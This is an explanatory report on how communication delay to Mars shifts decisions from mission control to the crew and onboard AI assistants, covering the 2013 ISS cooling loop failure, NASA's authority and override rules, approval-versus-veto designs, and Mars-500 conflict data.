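# Overseeing AI assistants when ground control is minutes or hours away

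## How delay changes the control of a crewed spacecraft

Mission control is the team on Earth that monitors, advises and commands a crewed spacecraft. Astronauts near Earth can ask it a question and hear the answer within seconds. On a voyage to Mars, this exchange can take three-quarters of an hour, and no signal gets through for periods of up to two weeks. A crew of perhaps four people and the onboard software would have to do much of what controllers do today. That software may include AI systems that detect faults, diagnose them and recommend or carry out a response. Before launch, someone has to settle which decisions the crew will make, which the software will make and which can wait for Earth.

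Authority is the right to make a decision that others must follow. Oversight is watching what a person or a machine does while having the means to correct or stop it. Under a long delay, controllers can still watch but can't step in in time, so a controller who sees a mistake on video 20 minutes after it happened can only comment on it. Escalation is passing a decision or a warning to someone with more authority or knowledge. Because no crew has yet travelled beyond the Moon's vicinity, much of the evidence comes from analog missions, which simulate a flight on Earth, in isolation or in a harsh setting, to study how crews work.

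### Who runs a spacecraft today

People on the ground largely operate the International Space Station for the astronauts who live on it. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, in *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, count 15 to 20 specialists in the front room of mission control in Houston. With the back rooms and the Mission Evaluation Room, where the hardware engineers sit, the daytime total is more than 80. The NASA scientist Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, puts the flight controllers' combined console experience at about 660 years across 22 disciplines.

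Each specialist on the ground watches one system, such as power or cooling, through telemetry, the stream of measurements that the spacecraft sends down. The astronauts typically cannot see that stream and are not responsible for monitoring it, according to Buckland, Parisi and colleagues in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*. Controllers also send commands straight to the vehicle, sometimes without the crew knowing. When an astronaut carries out a procedure, controllers follow along live and often read out the steps. The crew commonly stops partway through while engineers on Earth consult fault trees and debate what to do next.

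The flight director leads the control room and has authority over decisions in real time. Dempsey (2018), himself a flight director, explains in *The International Space Station* that the team writes flight rules before a mission. These are decisions that the station's managers have approved in advance for moments when there is no time to deliberate. If something goes wrong, the flight director first checks whether a rule covers it. If none does, the flight director consults the management team if there is time, and otherwise acts to protect the crew and the vehicle. Houston therefore already has a small version of the Mars problem, because the people with the most authority sometimes can't be reached quickly enough. It handles this by agreeing on what it can beforehand and letting the flight director decide the rest.

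### What software on board can do

Some of the station's software already acts without human approval. When a reading crosses a set limit, the fault detection, isolation and recovery software switches equipment off or reconfigures it, then raises an alarm. Vera describes the response to a fault as layered, with this software, the crew and the ground each contributing. For Mars, he wants onboard systems to automate as much as they safely can and work with the crew on the rest, while the ground manages everything that is not urgent.

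An onboard assistant can have any level of authority from advising to acting. With the least authority, it sorts alarms or points out trends. With more, it names the likely cause of a problem and recommends a procedure, or carries out the procedure once a human approves. With the most, it acts first and reports afterwards, as automatic shutdowns do now. Its practical influence may not match its formal authority, though. Four tired people with thirty alarms sounding may simply do what the assistant recommends, in which case an assistant that only advises has in effect made the decision.

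Vera lists several gaps for time-critical faults, including live diagnosis from telemetry on board, a way to combine statistical AI with rule-based software, and a way for the crew to inhibit automation that is doing the wrong thing. He also wants astronauts to give the software their own observations and hypotheses, because people and AI succeed and fail in different ways. In 2022, Buckland and colleagues set out a stricter division, in which AI would help a small crew watch the data and humans would do the creative and critical thinking. They were judging the software of the time and did not test that judgment, so it seems a weak basis for fixing the division of labour on a spacecraft that has yet to fly.

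### How long a signal takes

The one-way delay is the distance divided by the speed of light, about 299,792 kilometres per second. The Moon is about 384,400 kilometres away, so the delay is about 1.3 seconds. The table lists delays for greater distances, calculated the same way from rounded figures.

| Destination | Distance from Earth | One-way delay | Round-trip delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,400 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
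| Mars at its nearest | 55 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | 401 million km | 22 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Jupiter | 590–970 million km | 33–54 minutes | 1.1–1.8 hours |
| Saturn | 1.2–1.66 billion km | 1.1–1.5 hours | 2.2–3.1 hours |
| Neptune | 4.3–4.7 billion km | 4.0–4.4 hours | 8.0–8.7 hours |
| Voyager 1 | 25.9 billion km | 24 hours | 48 hours |

These are minimum times, because relay equipment adds to them. Near the Moon, the equipment adds more than the distance does. Parisi and colleagues expect round-trip delays of 4 to 14 seconds on NASA's Artemis missions, compared with about 3 seconds during Apollo.

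Crews at Mars also lose contact with Earth during solar conjunction, when Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth. This happens roughly every 26 months. Parisi and colleagues put the blackout at nearly two weeks, and Vera gives the same upper limit. A crew on a three-year mission should expect one such blackout.

For now, only uncrewed spacecraft operate with delays of hours. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is the extreme case. In November 2026, *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone* (Gohd, 2026) reported that signals take a full day to reach it. The probe passed that mark during a fault. It had sent only a carrier tone, with no data, since 14 November, according to *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (Jspace News, 2026). Engineers investigating the fault must wait at least two days to see the result of any command they send.

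### When Earth can still decide

Whether a delay matters depends on how fast the trouble develops. The time to harm is how long a problem can run before it causes damage that nobody can undo. Earth can make the decision only if

time to harm > round-trip delay + time the ground needs to work the problem + time to carry out the answer.

Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, give an example with 20 minutes of delay each way and 15 minutes of work on the ground. A fault occurs at minute 0. Telemetry of the fault reaches Earth at minute 20, controllers send their advice at minute 35, and the crew receives it at minute 55. If acting on the advice takes another ten minutes, controllers can handle only problems that take more than 65 minutes to become irreversible.

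A bigger or faster team on the ground would be of limited help, because even an instant answer reaches the crew 40 minutes after they ask. The spacecraft's state may also have changed by then. Even if controllers watch until the moment they transmit, their newest data are 40 minutes old when the crew reads the message. A single clarifying question from Earth adds another round trip, plus the time the crew takes to answer. During a blackout, the communication delay alone can be two weeks, so the other delays hardly matter.

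Nobody can know whether waiting is safe without first estimating the time to harm, which controllers call time-to-effect. Vera lists this estimate among the jobs that ground teams do today and that depend on near-real-time contact. At Mars, the crew or its software therefore has to make the estimate without Earth's help to determine whether the crew can wait for Earth.

Ground control can be too slow to help even when the communication delay is negligible. The International Space Station's outer cooling system uses ammonia, and a leak into the cabin could kill the crew in seconds, according to Dempsey's book. When the ammonia alarm sounds, software automatically stops the ventilation. The astronauts put on masks, close the hatch between the American and Russian segments and test the air on the Russian side. Ground teams prepare this response in advance through design, training and procedures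 because they could contribute little during the emergency.

### Cooling Loop A, December 2013

NASA's researchers have repeatedly studied one failure on the station because the record is detailed and the first two hours were busy. The station sheds heat through two external loops of pumped ammonia, A and B. On 11 December 2013, shortly after controllers turned a radiator ahead of a routine engine firing, software switched off the pump in Loop A because the ammonia had become too cold. About half of the equipment the loops serve lost cooling.

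Wu, Parisi and colleagues count six alarms in the first minute, four of them audible on board, and more than 30 in the first half hour (*Determining Simulation Fidelity Necessary for Evaluating Onboard Vehicle Capabilities and Crew Roles*, 2024). Mission control told the astronauts that it knew about the fault and was responding, and that they should carry on with their day. One controller then began the procedure to restart the pump, which had to start within minutes, while others moved critical equipment to the second loop because some of it, Dempsey writes, could have overheated "in a matter of minutes". Meanwhile, specialists worked out what else could safely go without power.

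About half an hour in, the team noticed that the loop was still too cold, even though they had restarted the pump and commanded a flow control valve to keep the ammonia away from the cold radiator. The valve's actual position apparently differed from its reported one. Controllers began sending commands to move the valve and see how the loop responded, while engineers in the Mission Evaluation Room went through its operating history and manufacturing records, which existed only on the ground.

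This second problem meant that fixing only the overheating could lead to something worse. Equipment would overheat with the pump off, but running the pump with the valve stuck could send very cold ammonia into the heat exchangers, where a thin barrier separates the ammonia used outside the cabin from the water used inside. Ice in an exchanger could break that barrier and let ammonia into the cabin.

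The crew did little on the first day beyond helping to switch off some equipment towards evening. Boucher (2013) reported in *NASA ISS On-Orbit Status 12 December 2013* that by the next day ground controllers had isolated Loop A's heat exchangers and half the power loads in three modules were off. Work continued around the clock for 12 days, with a fourth shift to plan repairs, and astronauts finally replaced the pump module in two spacewalks.

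NASA said that day that neither the crew nor the station had been in any danger, in a statement reproduced in SpaceRef's *NASA Statement on Space Station Cooling Loop Shut Down*. The later studies describe potentially catastrophic threats. Both accounts can be right, because the danger stayed hypothetical while dozens of people watched live data and could act on it within minutes, which would not be possible at Mars.

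### The same failure on the way to Mars

In *Extreme Problem Solving II*, Parisi, McTigue and colleagues (2022) applied the timeline of the 2013 failure to a flight to Mars with a crew of four and a one-way communication delay of 20 minutes. They then looked for the moments when the crew could not wait for ground control.

The first alarms reach Earth at minute 20. By minute 30, the station's controllers had restarted the pump and found the second problem, but the Mars crew has heard nothing from Earth. If signs of the stuck valve appear at minute 30, they reach Earth at minute 50. If controllers then work for 15 minutes, their answer reaches the crew at minute 85. So the crew has to sort the alarms and start the pump procedure alone. In their fuller 2023 account of the replay, Parisi and colleagues give that procedure to two people, one to carry it out and one to check each step, as mission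 control does. The other two decide which equipment to switch off and which to move to backup cooling. The crew then has to notice that the restart has not solved the problem and test the valve by hand. It also has to keep writing to Earth throughout.

Ground controllers would not test the valve themselves, because they avoid "commanding in the blind", which means changing a vehicle's state based on old data and without promptly seeing the result. This is sensible, but it removes one of mission control's main tools. The replay also shows that the mistake most likely to be fatal is trusting the valve's commanded position, because the crew would think the loop was safe while dangerously cold fluid circulated through it.

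| Decision | Time available | Can it wait for Earth? |
|---|---|---|
| Work out which failure caused the alarms | Minutes | No |
| Begin restarting the pump | Minutes | No |
| Move critical equipment to other cooling, or switch it off | Minutes for the most sensitive items | No |
| Recognise the stuck valve and protect the heat exchangers | Short, once the pump runs again | No |
| Choose further tests of the valve | Hours or days, once the exchangers are isolated | Mostly, but the crew has to run them |
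| Search the valve's history and manufacturing records | Hours or days | Yes |
| Plan for a failure of Loop B | Days, at some risk | Yes, if the plan arrives before the failure does |
| Choose between more workarounds and a spacewalk | Days | Yes |

Each "no" comes from the replay. The other answers are inferences from how long the 2013 team took. The valve tests are a borderline case. NASA's researchers assign them to the crew within the first two hours, but the station's controllers kept testing for days with much of the equipment off. The crew may therefore be needed more to send each command and watch what happens than to choose which command to try. A Mars ship with smaller margins might not allow as much time for testing.

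Switching equipment off early made the unhurried response in 2013 possible. Every piece of equipment that stops producing heat lengthens the time to harm for the rest. This suggests that in the first hour a crew and its assistant have to slow the problem enough for Earth to help, but need not solve it themselves. Good emergency action can therefore change the time to harm, which the condition above treats as fixed.

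The replay is a reconstruction on paper, and the study describes its timeline as optimistic because the crew makes every correct move. It also doesn't test what an assistant would contribute. Sorting 30 alarms by probable common cause is probably the part of the work best suited to software, and a crew with that help might find the first half hour much less overwhelming than the replay suggests. But a wrong diagnosis from the same software, delivered confidently to four people with no one else to ask, could make it worse.

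Earth can handle more of the response to a slower failure, but the communication delay lengthens each repair attempt. In July 2010 the American oxygen generator on the station shut down, and the crew relied on the Russian unit. Wu and colleagues recount that the ground took two days to settle on replacing the faulty part. During the preparations the generator shut down again, and controllers tried several ways to revive it without success. They sent the crew back to normal work while they used the generator's data to trace the new fault. On a Mars mission with a backup supplying oxygen, controllers on Earth could still do nearly all of this thinking. But each attempt that needs a report and a considered reply would take 55 minutes, so five would take more than four and a half hours, not counting the time to carry them out.

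### Which functions move on board

From events like these, NASA's researchers have drawn up a rough list of what has to leave the ground as the round-trip delay grows. Parisi and colleagues give these steps:

- At about 3 seconds, piloting moves to the crew. Apollo astronauts flew the lunar lander themselves.
- At 5 to 10 seconds, the ground can no longer reliably catch mistakes as they happen, so the crew has to carry out complex tasks without live correction.
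- At 1 to 5 minutes, the crew has to make some time-critical decisions alone, such as restarting a vital system that has shut down.
- At about 10 minutes, managing the state of the vehicle and responding to unexpected faults move to the crew altogether. The ground keeps analysis and strategy.

The Apollo transcripts show why even the 5-to-10-second step matters. On Apollo 16, controllers spotted loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness and told his companion to secure them before they snagged. With six seconds of delay each way, the warning might well have come too late. In the more serious case of Apollo 13, controllers believed a fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left. The crew had to start up the lunar lander and save the navigation data in that time, although the usual data transfer took around 20 minutes. Mission control shortened the procedure as it went, dictating steps while three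 astronauts read them back and asked questions. A few seconds of delay on every exchange would have made the shortage of time worse.

The thresholds are based on analysis of past events, none of which had delays of this size. Parisi and colleagues call all delays beyond 3 seconds notional because there is no flight data for them. Experiments do not fill this gap. In the preliminary results of their later review, Parisi and colleagues found 22 papers that met their criteria. Only one tested a delay in the lunar range, and it studied air traffic controllers and pilots of uncrewed aircraft. Four studied problem-solving with a Mars-like delay, all at five minutes each way. That is a ten-minute round trip, which is about where the list ends.

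Taken at face value, the thresholds correspond to distances from Earth. A signal's round trip takes 10 seconds at 1.5 million kilometres, about four times the distance to the Moon. It takes one minute at 9 million kilometres and ten minutes at 90 million. Functions therefore pass to the crew one after another on the way to Mars, rather than all at once. Some could in principle return to the ground for a while when Mars is nearest Earth, because the round trip then takes only six minutes. The list sorts functions by delay alone, but a slow enough problem can still go to Earth at any distance, which is why Parisi and colleagues expect crews to keep using the ground's expertise whenever there is time.

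### How NASA rates the risk

NASA's Human System Risk Board tracks about 30 risks to people in space and ranks each by likelihood and consequence. Buckland and colleagues describe one of them as the risk that the crew "will not be able to keep the vehicle alive" as support from the ground shrinks. They reported in 2022 that the board rated it red (high) for Mars missions and for lunar missions longer than 30 days. NASA has since renamed the risk, but its *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations* still describes the same concern, that a crew may be unable to respond adequately to an unforeseen critical malfunction or to perform a safety-critical procedure.

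Solid flight history supports the likelihood half of the rating. The station averaged 1.7 faults a year that needed urgent diagnosis by the ground, and had three or four a year when it was new. Ten of the eleven crewed Apollo missions had significant anomalies in which the crew relied heavily on mission control in real time. At a constant 1.7 faults a year, the chance of at least one in 30 days is about 13 percent, which fits the board's estimate of more than 10 percent for a short mission. Over three years, the expected number is about five, and the chance of at least one exceeds 99 percent. A Mars ship should have fewer faults than the station because it would be smaller, but it would also be new, and the station had more faults when it was new.

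Distance does little to these frequencies beyond making missions longer, but it makes the consequences worse. A fault that mission control would have handled near Earth can lead to the loss of the crew or the mission when help arrives an hour late, no cargo ship can bring a spare part, and nobody can go home early. The evidence is weakest at the step between the two halves of the rating. The historical figures show how often crews needed the ground, but they can't show how often a crew of four, with or without good software, would have coped alone, because the ground was always available.

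## What NASA's rules say about crew, ground and automation

Federal regulations and NASA's engineering requirements both shape who controls a crewed spacecraft. The regulations establish who may give orders and who must follow them, while the engineering requirements determine what those people can physically do, such as switching off a program that is making a mistake. A Mars crew needs both, because a commander's legal authority to stop the software is no use if the spacecraft has no way to stop it or nobody on board can tell that it has gone wrong.

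### The commander and the flight director

A flight director is in charge of the International Space Station at all times, "directing real-time ISS operations" under the station's crew code of conduct, part of the *Space Flight* rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. The commander is the highest authority among the astronauts on board but works under the flight director and within the flight rules. Anyone NASA sends to the station who wilfully breaks the code risks a fine or up to a year in prison.

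The commander may act alone in limited circumstances, changing the crew's daily routine to deal with a contingency, do urgent work that protects people or equipment, or carry out critical flight operations. Astronauts need the flight director's permission before they alter or remove station property, unless immediate safety requires it. The commander must keep the flight director fully and promptly informed about the state of the station and the commands given on board. The flight director is responsible for everything outside the commander's authority.

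A NASA crew on the way to Mars would come under a different part of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers NASA missions other than those to the station and excludes commercially licensed flights. It gives the commander "absolute authority" to do whatever he or she thinks necessary to keep order, keep everyone on board safe and protect the spacecraft. This authority lasts from launch to landing on Earth and includes using physical force. In normal flight, the commander still answers to the flight director.

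This second arrangement suits a long delay much better. Nobody could follow the station's code at Mars, because it requires a flight director to direct operations in real time. The commander's duty to report would still make sense there, because a report is useful even when it arrives after the event.

Under the rule for other missions, the commander answers to the flight director except in emergencies "or when otherwise designated". NASA could presumably use that last phrase to put the commander in charge of normal operations, designating in advance the whole of a solar conjunction or any period when the delay exceeds some length, without changing the law. The regulation doesn't define an emergency, however. If a commander considers a slow leak an emergency and the flight director disagrees, the commander can act first, and they may not settle the disagreement until after the crew returns.

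NASA's rule for replacing an unfit commander suits a distant crew badly. NASA names the order of succession before each flight, but the NASA Administrator, or someone the Administrator designates, decides whether a commander is still fit to command. A commander confused by bad air could do a lot of damage in the 40 minutes it takes to send a question and get an answer. The Administrator could designate a crew member, perhaps the doctor, but NASA would have to arrange that before launch.

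### The engineering requirements in force

NASA certifies a spacecraft as human-rated before astronauts fly in it, under a directive called NPR 8705.2C. In December 2023, it moved the directive's technical requirements into a separate standard without changing them, and left aligning them with its Moon and Mars plans to a later revision (NASA, 2023). NASA's list of directives still includes NPR 8705.2C, although it gives the expiry date as July 2025.

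That directive governs the Orion capsule and its rocket. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out a very similar list for NASA's other crewed systems beyond low Earth orbit, which would include a Mars ship. But an appendix of unfinished work includes evaluating whether the operational and design requirements are applicable and adequate for Mars missions. The clauses below are therefore the best available guide to what NASA would require of a Mars ship, and NASA may change them.

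A third document, the human-system standard NASA-STD-3001, covers how people and equipment work together. NASA (2026) issued its latest revision in July 2026, changing the requirements for enabling, inhibiting and suppressing alerts. NASA had replaced the requirements for automated and robotic systems in 2023, dropping ten and adding fourteen. Neither the 2026 revision nor the one before it, in May 2025, lists a material change to them. In its overview of the standard, NASA counts ten of the fourteen as necessary for human rating. They include override and shut-down, recovery from failed automation, a safe mode, and two requirements on the clarity of "decision aids" and notification of their limitations. An assistant that only gives advice would presumably be a decision aid.

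An AI assistant also has to meet NASA's general software rules. The agency's software engineering handbook directs developers of human-rated software to both the Class A software requirements and the human-rating standard. Bayt uses a definition of software that covers programs with their associated data, commercial products and automatically generated code, which is broad enough to include a trained model.

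Testing alone does not satisfy these requirements. Bayt concedes that for complex software it is "very difficult to definitively prove the absence of hazardous behavior". The spacecraft must therefore be able to limit the damage when critical software misbehaves. Software is critical if its behaviour could lead to a catastrophe or force the crew to abandon the mission, and hazardous behaviour includes giving wrong outputs. On a plain reading, an assistant that cannot act could still be critical software if following its bad advice could kill the crew. The argument that it needs less scrutiny because a human makes the final decision would therefore be weak.

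### Functions that must work without Earth

A deep-space system must be able to perform, without help from Earth, every function whose loss would cause a catastrophe. Bayt defines a catastrophe as an event that could kill or permanently disable a crew member. The requirement also covers functions that support contingencies and aborts, though each program decides how many of those to include, with the goal of including them all. Slow hazards are exempt when a return vehicle is present, because the crew can go home instead. This exception makes sense near the Moon, a few days from Earth, but is little help to a crew at Mars, who would need months to get back.

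NASA uses "autonomous" in two senses, which causes some confusion. In the human-rating documents it means independent of Earth, and in the human-system standard it means working without a human. An astronaut who restarts a cooling pump from a printed checklist, without help from Earth, is autonomous in the first sense, but the pump is not autonomous in the second. NASA's requirement for independence from Earth is therefore not a requirement for AI. A designer can meet it with trained people, conventional software, an AI assistant or some mixture, though the workload of a small crew is a reason to use software.

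The rules are less clear about how much diagnosis has to move on board. The spacecraft must detect faults in critical systems and alert the crew, wherever they are in the cabin, soon enough for the alert to be useful. It must also be able to isolate and recover from these faults where the design allows. Bayt requires health and performance data that people can use to resolve anomalies during the mission. Each program chooses which data to provide, with the agreement of NASA's technical authorities, the officials responsible for engineering, safety and health requirements. A program could meet this requirement and still leave a component's manufacturing records in Houston.

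### When the crew can override software

Under the requirements in Bayt, the crew must be able to manually override "higher-level software control/automation" whenever switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe. Examples of such automation are an automatic abort, a change of configuration and a change of operating mode. An assistant that chose and ran emergency procedures would surely be covered too.

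The limitation to higher-level software is practical. A person can open or close a valve that a computer controls, but can't work the individual valves that meter fuel to an engine, so the designers provide a throttle instead. The exception for dangerous handovers has larger consequences. The program manager and the technical authorities decide how to implement the override and record it in the certification documents. If they conclude that no human could safely take over during some phase of flight, no one will be able to override the software in that phase, and people on Earth will have made that decision years before launch.

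Even a working override helps only if

time to notice the error + time to judge it + time to take over < time to harm.

The wiring and the switch affect only the last item on the left. For example, a crew that trusted the commanded position of the stuck valve in Loop A would have no reason to reach for the override. An alarm might not help, because alarms signal faults that the software has detected, and software that has misread the situation may not detect any.

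People also override software that is right. Suppose an assistant makes 100 decisions and gets 95 of them right. The crew catches three of the five errors but wrongly reverses five of the good decisions, which leaves seven bad decisions instead of five. The override may still be worth having if the crew catches the deadly errors, but its value depends on how well the crew can judge the assistant's decisions, and having an override doesn't show that they can judge them well.

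NASA's rule for flying the spacecraft by hand is stricter. The crew must be able to control the flight path manually, and Bayt rules out a design that limits them to options offered by the automatic guidance. The most robust design uses a separate control system that bypasses the failed one. An accompanying note adds that nobody can fly safely by hand without displays, telemetry, windows or some other way to know what the vehicle is doing. The same reasoning seems to apply to diagnosis. A crew that can see only the assistant's three suggested explanations, with data the assistant has selected, is much like a pilot who can choose only among the computer's routes. To judge the assistant's explanations, the crew would need some raw sensor readings that don't come through the assistant, and enough training to interpret them.

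### Approving an action and vetoing it

A human can control an automated action by approval or by veto. Under approval, the software proposes an action and waits until someone agrees. Under veto, the software announces an action and carries it out unless someone stops it. The two look similar in routine operations, but if nobody answers, the action goes ahead only under veto.

NASA already lets the crew veto an automatic action when there is no time to wait for approval. Its 2023 standard requires a crewed system to start an abort automatically during launch when it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically. The crew and the ground must each be able to start an abort too, because they will probably have more data than the automatic system. The crew can also inhibit an automatic abort. The default is to abort because a few seconds of hesitation could kill everyone aboard, whereas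 an unnecessary abort would most likely only end the mission.

In the earlier example of a 20-minute delay each way, an approval or a veto from Earth takes 55 minutes. An assistant that announces its plan and waits only ten minutes therefore gives Earth no chance to veto it, though a diagram of the system might show a veto. If the assistant waits the full 55 minutes, it is no faster than one that asks permission, except when Earth has no objection and never replies. During a blackout, requiring Earth's approval delays the action for up to two weeks, while a rule that Earth may veto lets the assistant go ahead without any check from Earth.

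The crew can veto an action within minutes, but only if someone is awake and looking at the right screen. This suggests choosing between approval and veto according to whether acting wrongly or failing to act would be worse. An assistant could reasonably switch off a laboratory freezer unless someone objects, since the crew can switch it on again. It should ask before venting a tank, because nobody can put the contents back. If a fault will cause harm before a person can read the message, neither approach works, and the software has to act within preapproved limits and report afterwards.

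A spacecraft could meet the override requirement with software that asks for approval before acting, or with software that acts at once and lets the crew reverse the action. The difference may be small for a pump, but an override is useless if it comes after an action that nobody can reverse.

### How much a crew may decide

Crew autonomy is how far a crew plans and decides without waiting for mission control. The rough scale below runs from full ground control to a crew that sets its own objectives, and shows how each level compares with the regulations.

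| Level | The ground decides | The crew decides | Place in the regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground directs | Objectives, plan and most steps | How to carry out instructions, and urgent safety measures | Close to normal work on the station |
| Crew adjusts | Objectives and plan | Changes to the day's routine | The station commander may do this for contingencies and urgent work |
| Crew plans | Objectives and limits | The plan and the order of work | Possible where the flight director delegates it |
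| Crew sets objectives | Little, though it advises | Objectives as well as plans | On a Mars mission, would probably need a designation by NASA |

One crew can be at several levels at once. It might plan its own housekeeping while scientists on Earth choose where it drills. It can also move up the scale when contact stops and back down when contact returns, if both sides know in advance when the change will happen.

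The scale measures how independent a crew is from Earth, but not how independent it is from the assistant. A crew that accepts the software's plan every morning formally plans its own work, but some of the authority that mission control in Houston gave up has gone to the assistant and the engineers who built it.

### When crew, assistant and Earth disagree

The assistant might conclude that a sensor has failed and recommend running the pump, while the commander thinks the sensor is right and wants to stop the pump. If Earth can't answer in time, the commander decides under the Code of Federal Regulations, because the chain of command consists of people and the commander's authority extends to everything aboard, including the assistant, which is equipment. The commander may overrule the assistant, or follow it over the objections of the astronaut who knows the cooling system best, and has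 no duty under the regulation to consult anyone first.

The regulation can't settle whether the commander or the assistant is right. It also leaves open how much evidence should justify overriding the assistant, whether a second person should check, and what to do if a safe intermediate step would give the crew more time. Flight rules could cover these questions. For example, a rule could require the crew to take whichever action is easiest to reverse when the commander and the assistant disagree, and to report both opinions to Earth. This would also help when a commander trusts the software too much, a danger that absolute authority doesn't reduce.

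Asking a second copy of the assistant would be a poor way to settle the matter. Bayt warns that several computers running identical software can fail at once if they all encounter the same unexpected condition, and prefers a backup that works differently. Two copies of one model, given the same misleading sensor reading, will probably make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other. A simple physical model of the cooling loop might be a better check, even if it is much less capable.

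Controllers on Earth can also undo a crew decision without knowing it. Suppose the pump stops at minute 0. Controllers see this at minute 20 and, at minute 35, send a command to restart it. The crew restart the pump themselves, then discover the stuck valve at minute 40 and switch the pump off again to protect the heat exchangers. The command from Earth arrives at minute 55 and turns the pump back on. The requirements in Bayt call for both crew control and remote control wherever either would prevent a catastrophe, but these clauses do not rank one above the other. Controllers are reluctant to send commands without knowing the spacecraft's current state, which makes the accident less likely. It would be more dependable for the spacecraft to hold any command from Earth that is based on an outdated state until someone on board accepts it.

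A software update raises the same problem more slowly. NASA has to repeat a human-rating certification after a "substantial" change to a system's architecture or operation. Engineers might improve the assistant halfway through a three-year mission and send the new version to the crew. If its answers change in ways the crew has not practised with, their experience becomes a less reliable guide to when to trust it, however good the new version is. Bayt does not specify whether such an update counts as substantial, or whether a commander may refuse it.

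## Mars-500: conflict with mission control during 520 days of isolation

The regulations rely on a commander to keep the flight director informed and on each to accept the other's share of authority. On a flight lasting years, that cooperation could weaken long before anyone broke a rule. The longest test of it was Mars-500, a project in Moscow in which the Institute of Biomedical Problems (IBMP), a Russian state research centre, sealed volunteers in a mock spacecraft with a working mission control outside. The project isolated crews for 14 days in 2007, 105 days in 2009 and 520 days in 2010–11.

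### The 520-day mission

Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, followed the six men of the longest mission from 3 June 2010 to 4 November 2011. Three were Russian, two European and one Chinese. Their average age was 32, and their backgrounds were much like those of real astronauts. They shared 550 cubic metres. The European Space Agency's overview, *Mars500*, adds that they maintained the life support and other systems and dealt with simulated emergencies and equipment failures. On 12 February 2011, day 255, three men "landed" by moving into a separate module, from which they made three walks on a mock Martian surface. The other three stayed in "orbit".

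Basner and colleagues say the communication delay lasted from day 54 to day 470. Gushin, Shved and colleagues (2012), in *Crew-MC interaction during communication delay in MARS-500*, give days 35 to 490 and a maximum delay of 12 minutes each way. During the delay, the crew had no telephone link to mission control. Instead, they recorded video messages on their laptops, which was faster than writing and let them show controllers a part or a fault. The crew and controllers settled all the important questions about logistics, scheduling and experiments by video, and used written messages only to confirm these agreements.

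The organisers changed the communication delay as the simulated ship moved. The mission log IBMP kept online lists the ship's distance from Earth on various days, which readers can use to calculate the delay.

| Mission day | Simulated distance from Earth | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 79.7 million km | 4.4 minutes |
| 313 | 160.5 million km | 8.9 minutes |
| 352 | 220.6 million km | 12.3 minutes |
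| 401 | 128.9 million km | 7.2 minutes |
| 436 | 48.2 million km | 2.7 minutes |
| 471 | 1.8 million km | 6 seconds |

Interpolating between these entries gives a delay of roughly five to seven minutes around the landing. The maximum came about three months later.

### What the men reported each week

Every week for 74 weeks, each man filled in a questionnaire asking whether he had a conflict with another crew member or with mission control, at that moment or in the past seven days. The men completed all 444 questionnaires and reported 41 conflicts with mission control and 8 within the crew.

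Basner and colleagues compared a 30-day period around the landing with the time before and after it. The men reported 23 of the 41 conflicts with mission control before this period and 12 after it, which leaves six during it. The rate was therefore about 2.8 reports per 30 days before the period, six during it and 1.5 afterwards.

The figures count the weeks in which each man felt he was in conflict, rather than individual quarrels. The researchers would have counted six conflicts if all six men objected to one instruction in the same week, but only one if a single man argued with controllers three times in a week. One dispute about the landing that bothered three men for two weeks would be enough to produce the whole peak.

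Two men, known only as *e* and *f*, reported 51 and 34 percent of the conflicts. The other four reported about seven conflicts between them in 17 months. *e* and *f* also gave the highest ratings for stress and physical exhaustion. *e* was the only man who often reported symptoms of depression, which reached a mild or moderate level in 8 of the 74 weeks. *f* developed insomnia that worsened during the mission, and he averaged six and a half hours of sleep. He also accounted for 64 percent of the crew's lapses on a weekly test of alertness.

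Stress may have made these two quicker to see a conflict, or the conflicts may have added to their stress. Their jobs may also have involved the most contact with mission control, but readers can't check this because Basner and colleagues withheld each man's role to protect his identity.

*e* and *f* may also have been more honest than the others. Before the mission, the men took a test of how much they adjust their answers to make a good impression. *e* scored 25 out of 100, by far the lowest in the crew, so he may have reported conflicts that others left out. But *f* scored 81, which tied for the highest, and he still reported a third of the conflicts.

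### What six men can show

The ratio of 41 to 8 is hard to interpret because there is no obvious ratio to compare it with. Controllers assigned most of the work, which may have created more occasions for conflict with them. Crewmates had to keep living together, which gave them a reason to avoid quarrels with each other and perhaps to leave them off the questionnaire. The questionnaire didn't record what each conflict was about, and the controllers didn't fill one in. IBMP had no second crew living in the same chambers without a communication delay, so nobody knows how many of the 41 conflicts would have happened without it.

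The delay was longest around day 352, but reports of conflict peaked when it was about half as long. They became rarer afterwards, even though for nearly five months the delay was still longer than it had been just before the landing. This is some evidence against the idea that conflict rises with every extra minute of delay.

The uneven split is weak evidence, though. Even if all 35 reports from before and after the landing period were independent, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 12 would come up by chance about 9 percent of the time. The reports are not independent, since a man who is angry one week may well still be angry the next, so the true probability is higher. Basner and colleagues also cite an analysis by IBMP researchers that found much more communication with mission control during the landing, and more negative and critical remarks in the crew's messages. The men may have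 argued more because they had more to discuss.

The simulation left out weightlessness, radiation and any real danger of death, and the crew was all male. About 90 other experiments were running in the same chambers. Crew members had to give blood and fill in forms for dozens of research teams, so they may have had grievances that a crew on the way to Mars would not have.

### More freedom for the crew, less certainty for controllers

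Basner and colleagues suggest that more crew autonomy might reduce conflict with mission control. IBMP had already tried more autonomy during the 105-day mission, which had a crew of four Russian and two European men. *High versus low crewmember autonomy during a 105-day Mars simulation mission* (Kanas, Harris and colleagues, 2011) describes a study in which the crew and 18 mission control staff were given weekly questionnaires. For the first ten weeks, mission control wrote the schedule and talked to the crew in real time. For the last five, the crew planned and revised its own schedule, and messages took longer to arrive. A 2010 conference abstract by Kanas, Harris and colleagues, with the same title, gives the delay as 40 minutes.

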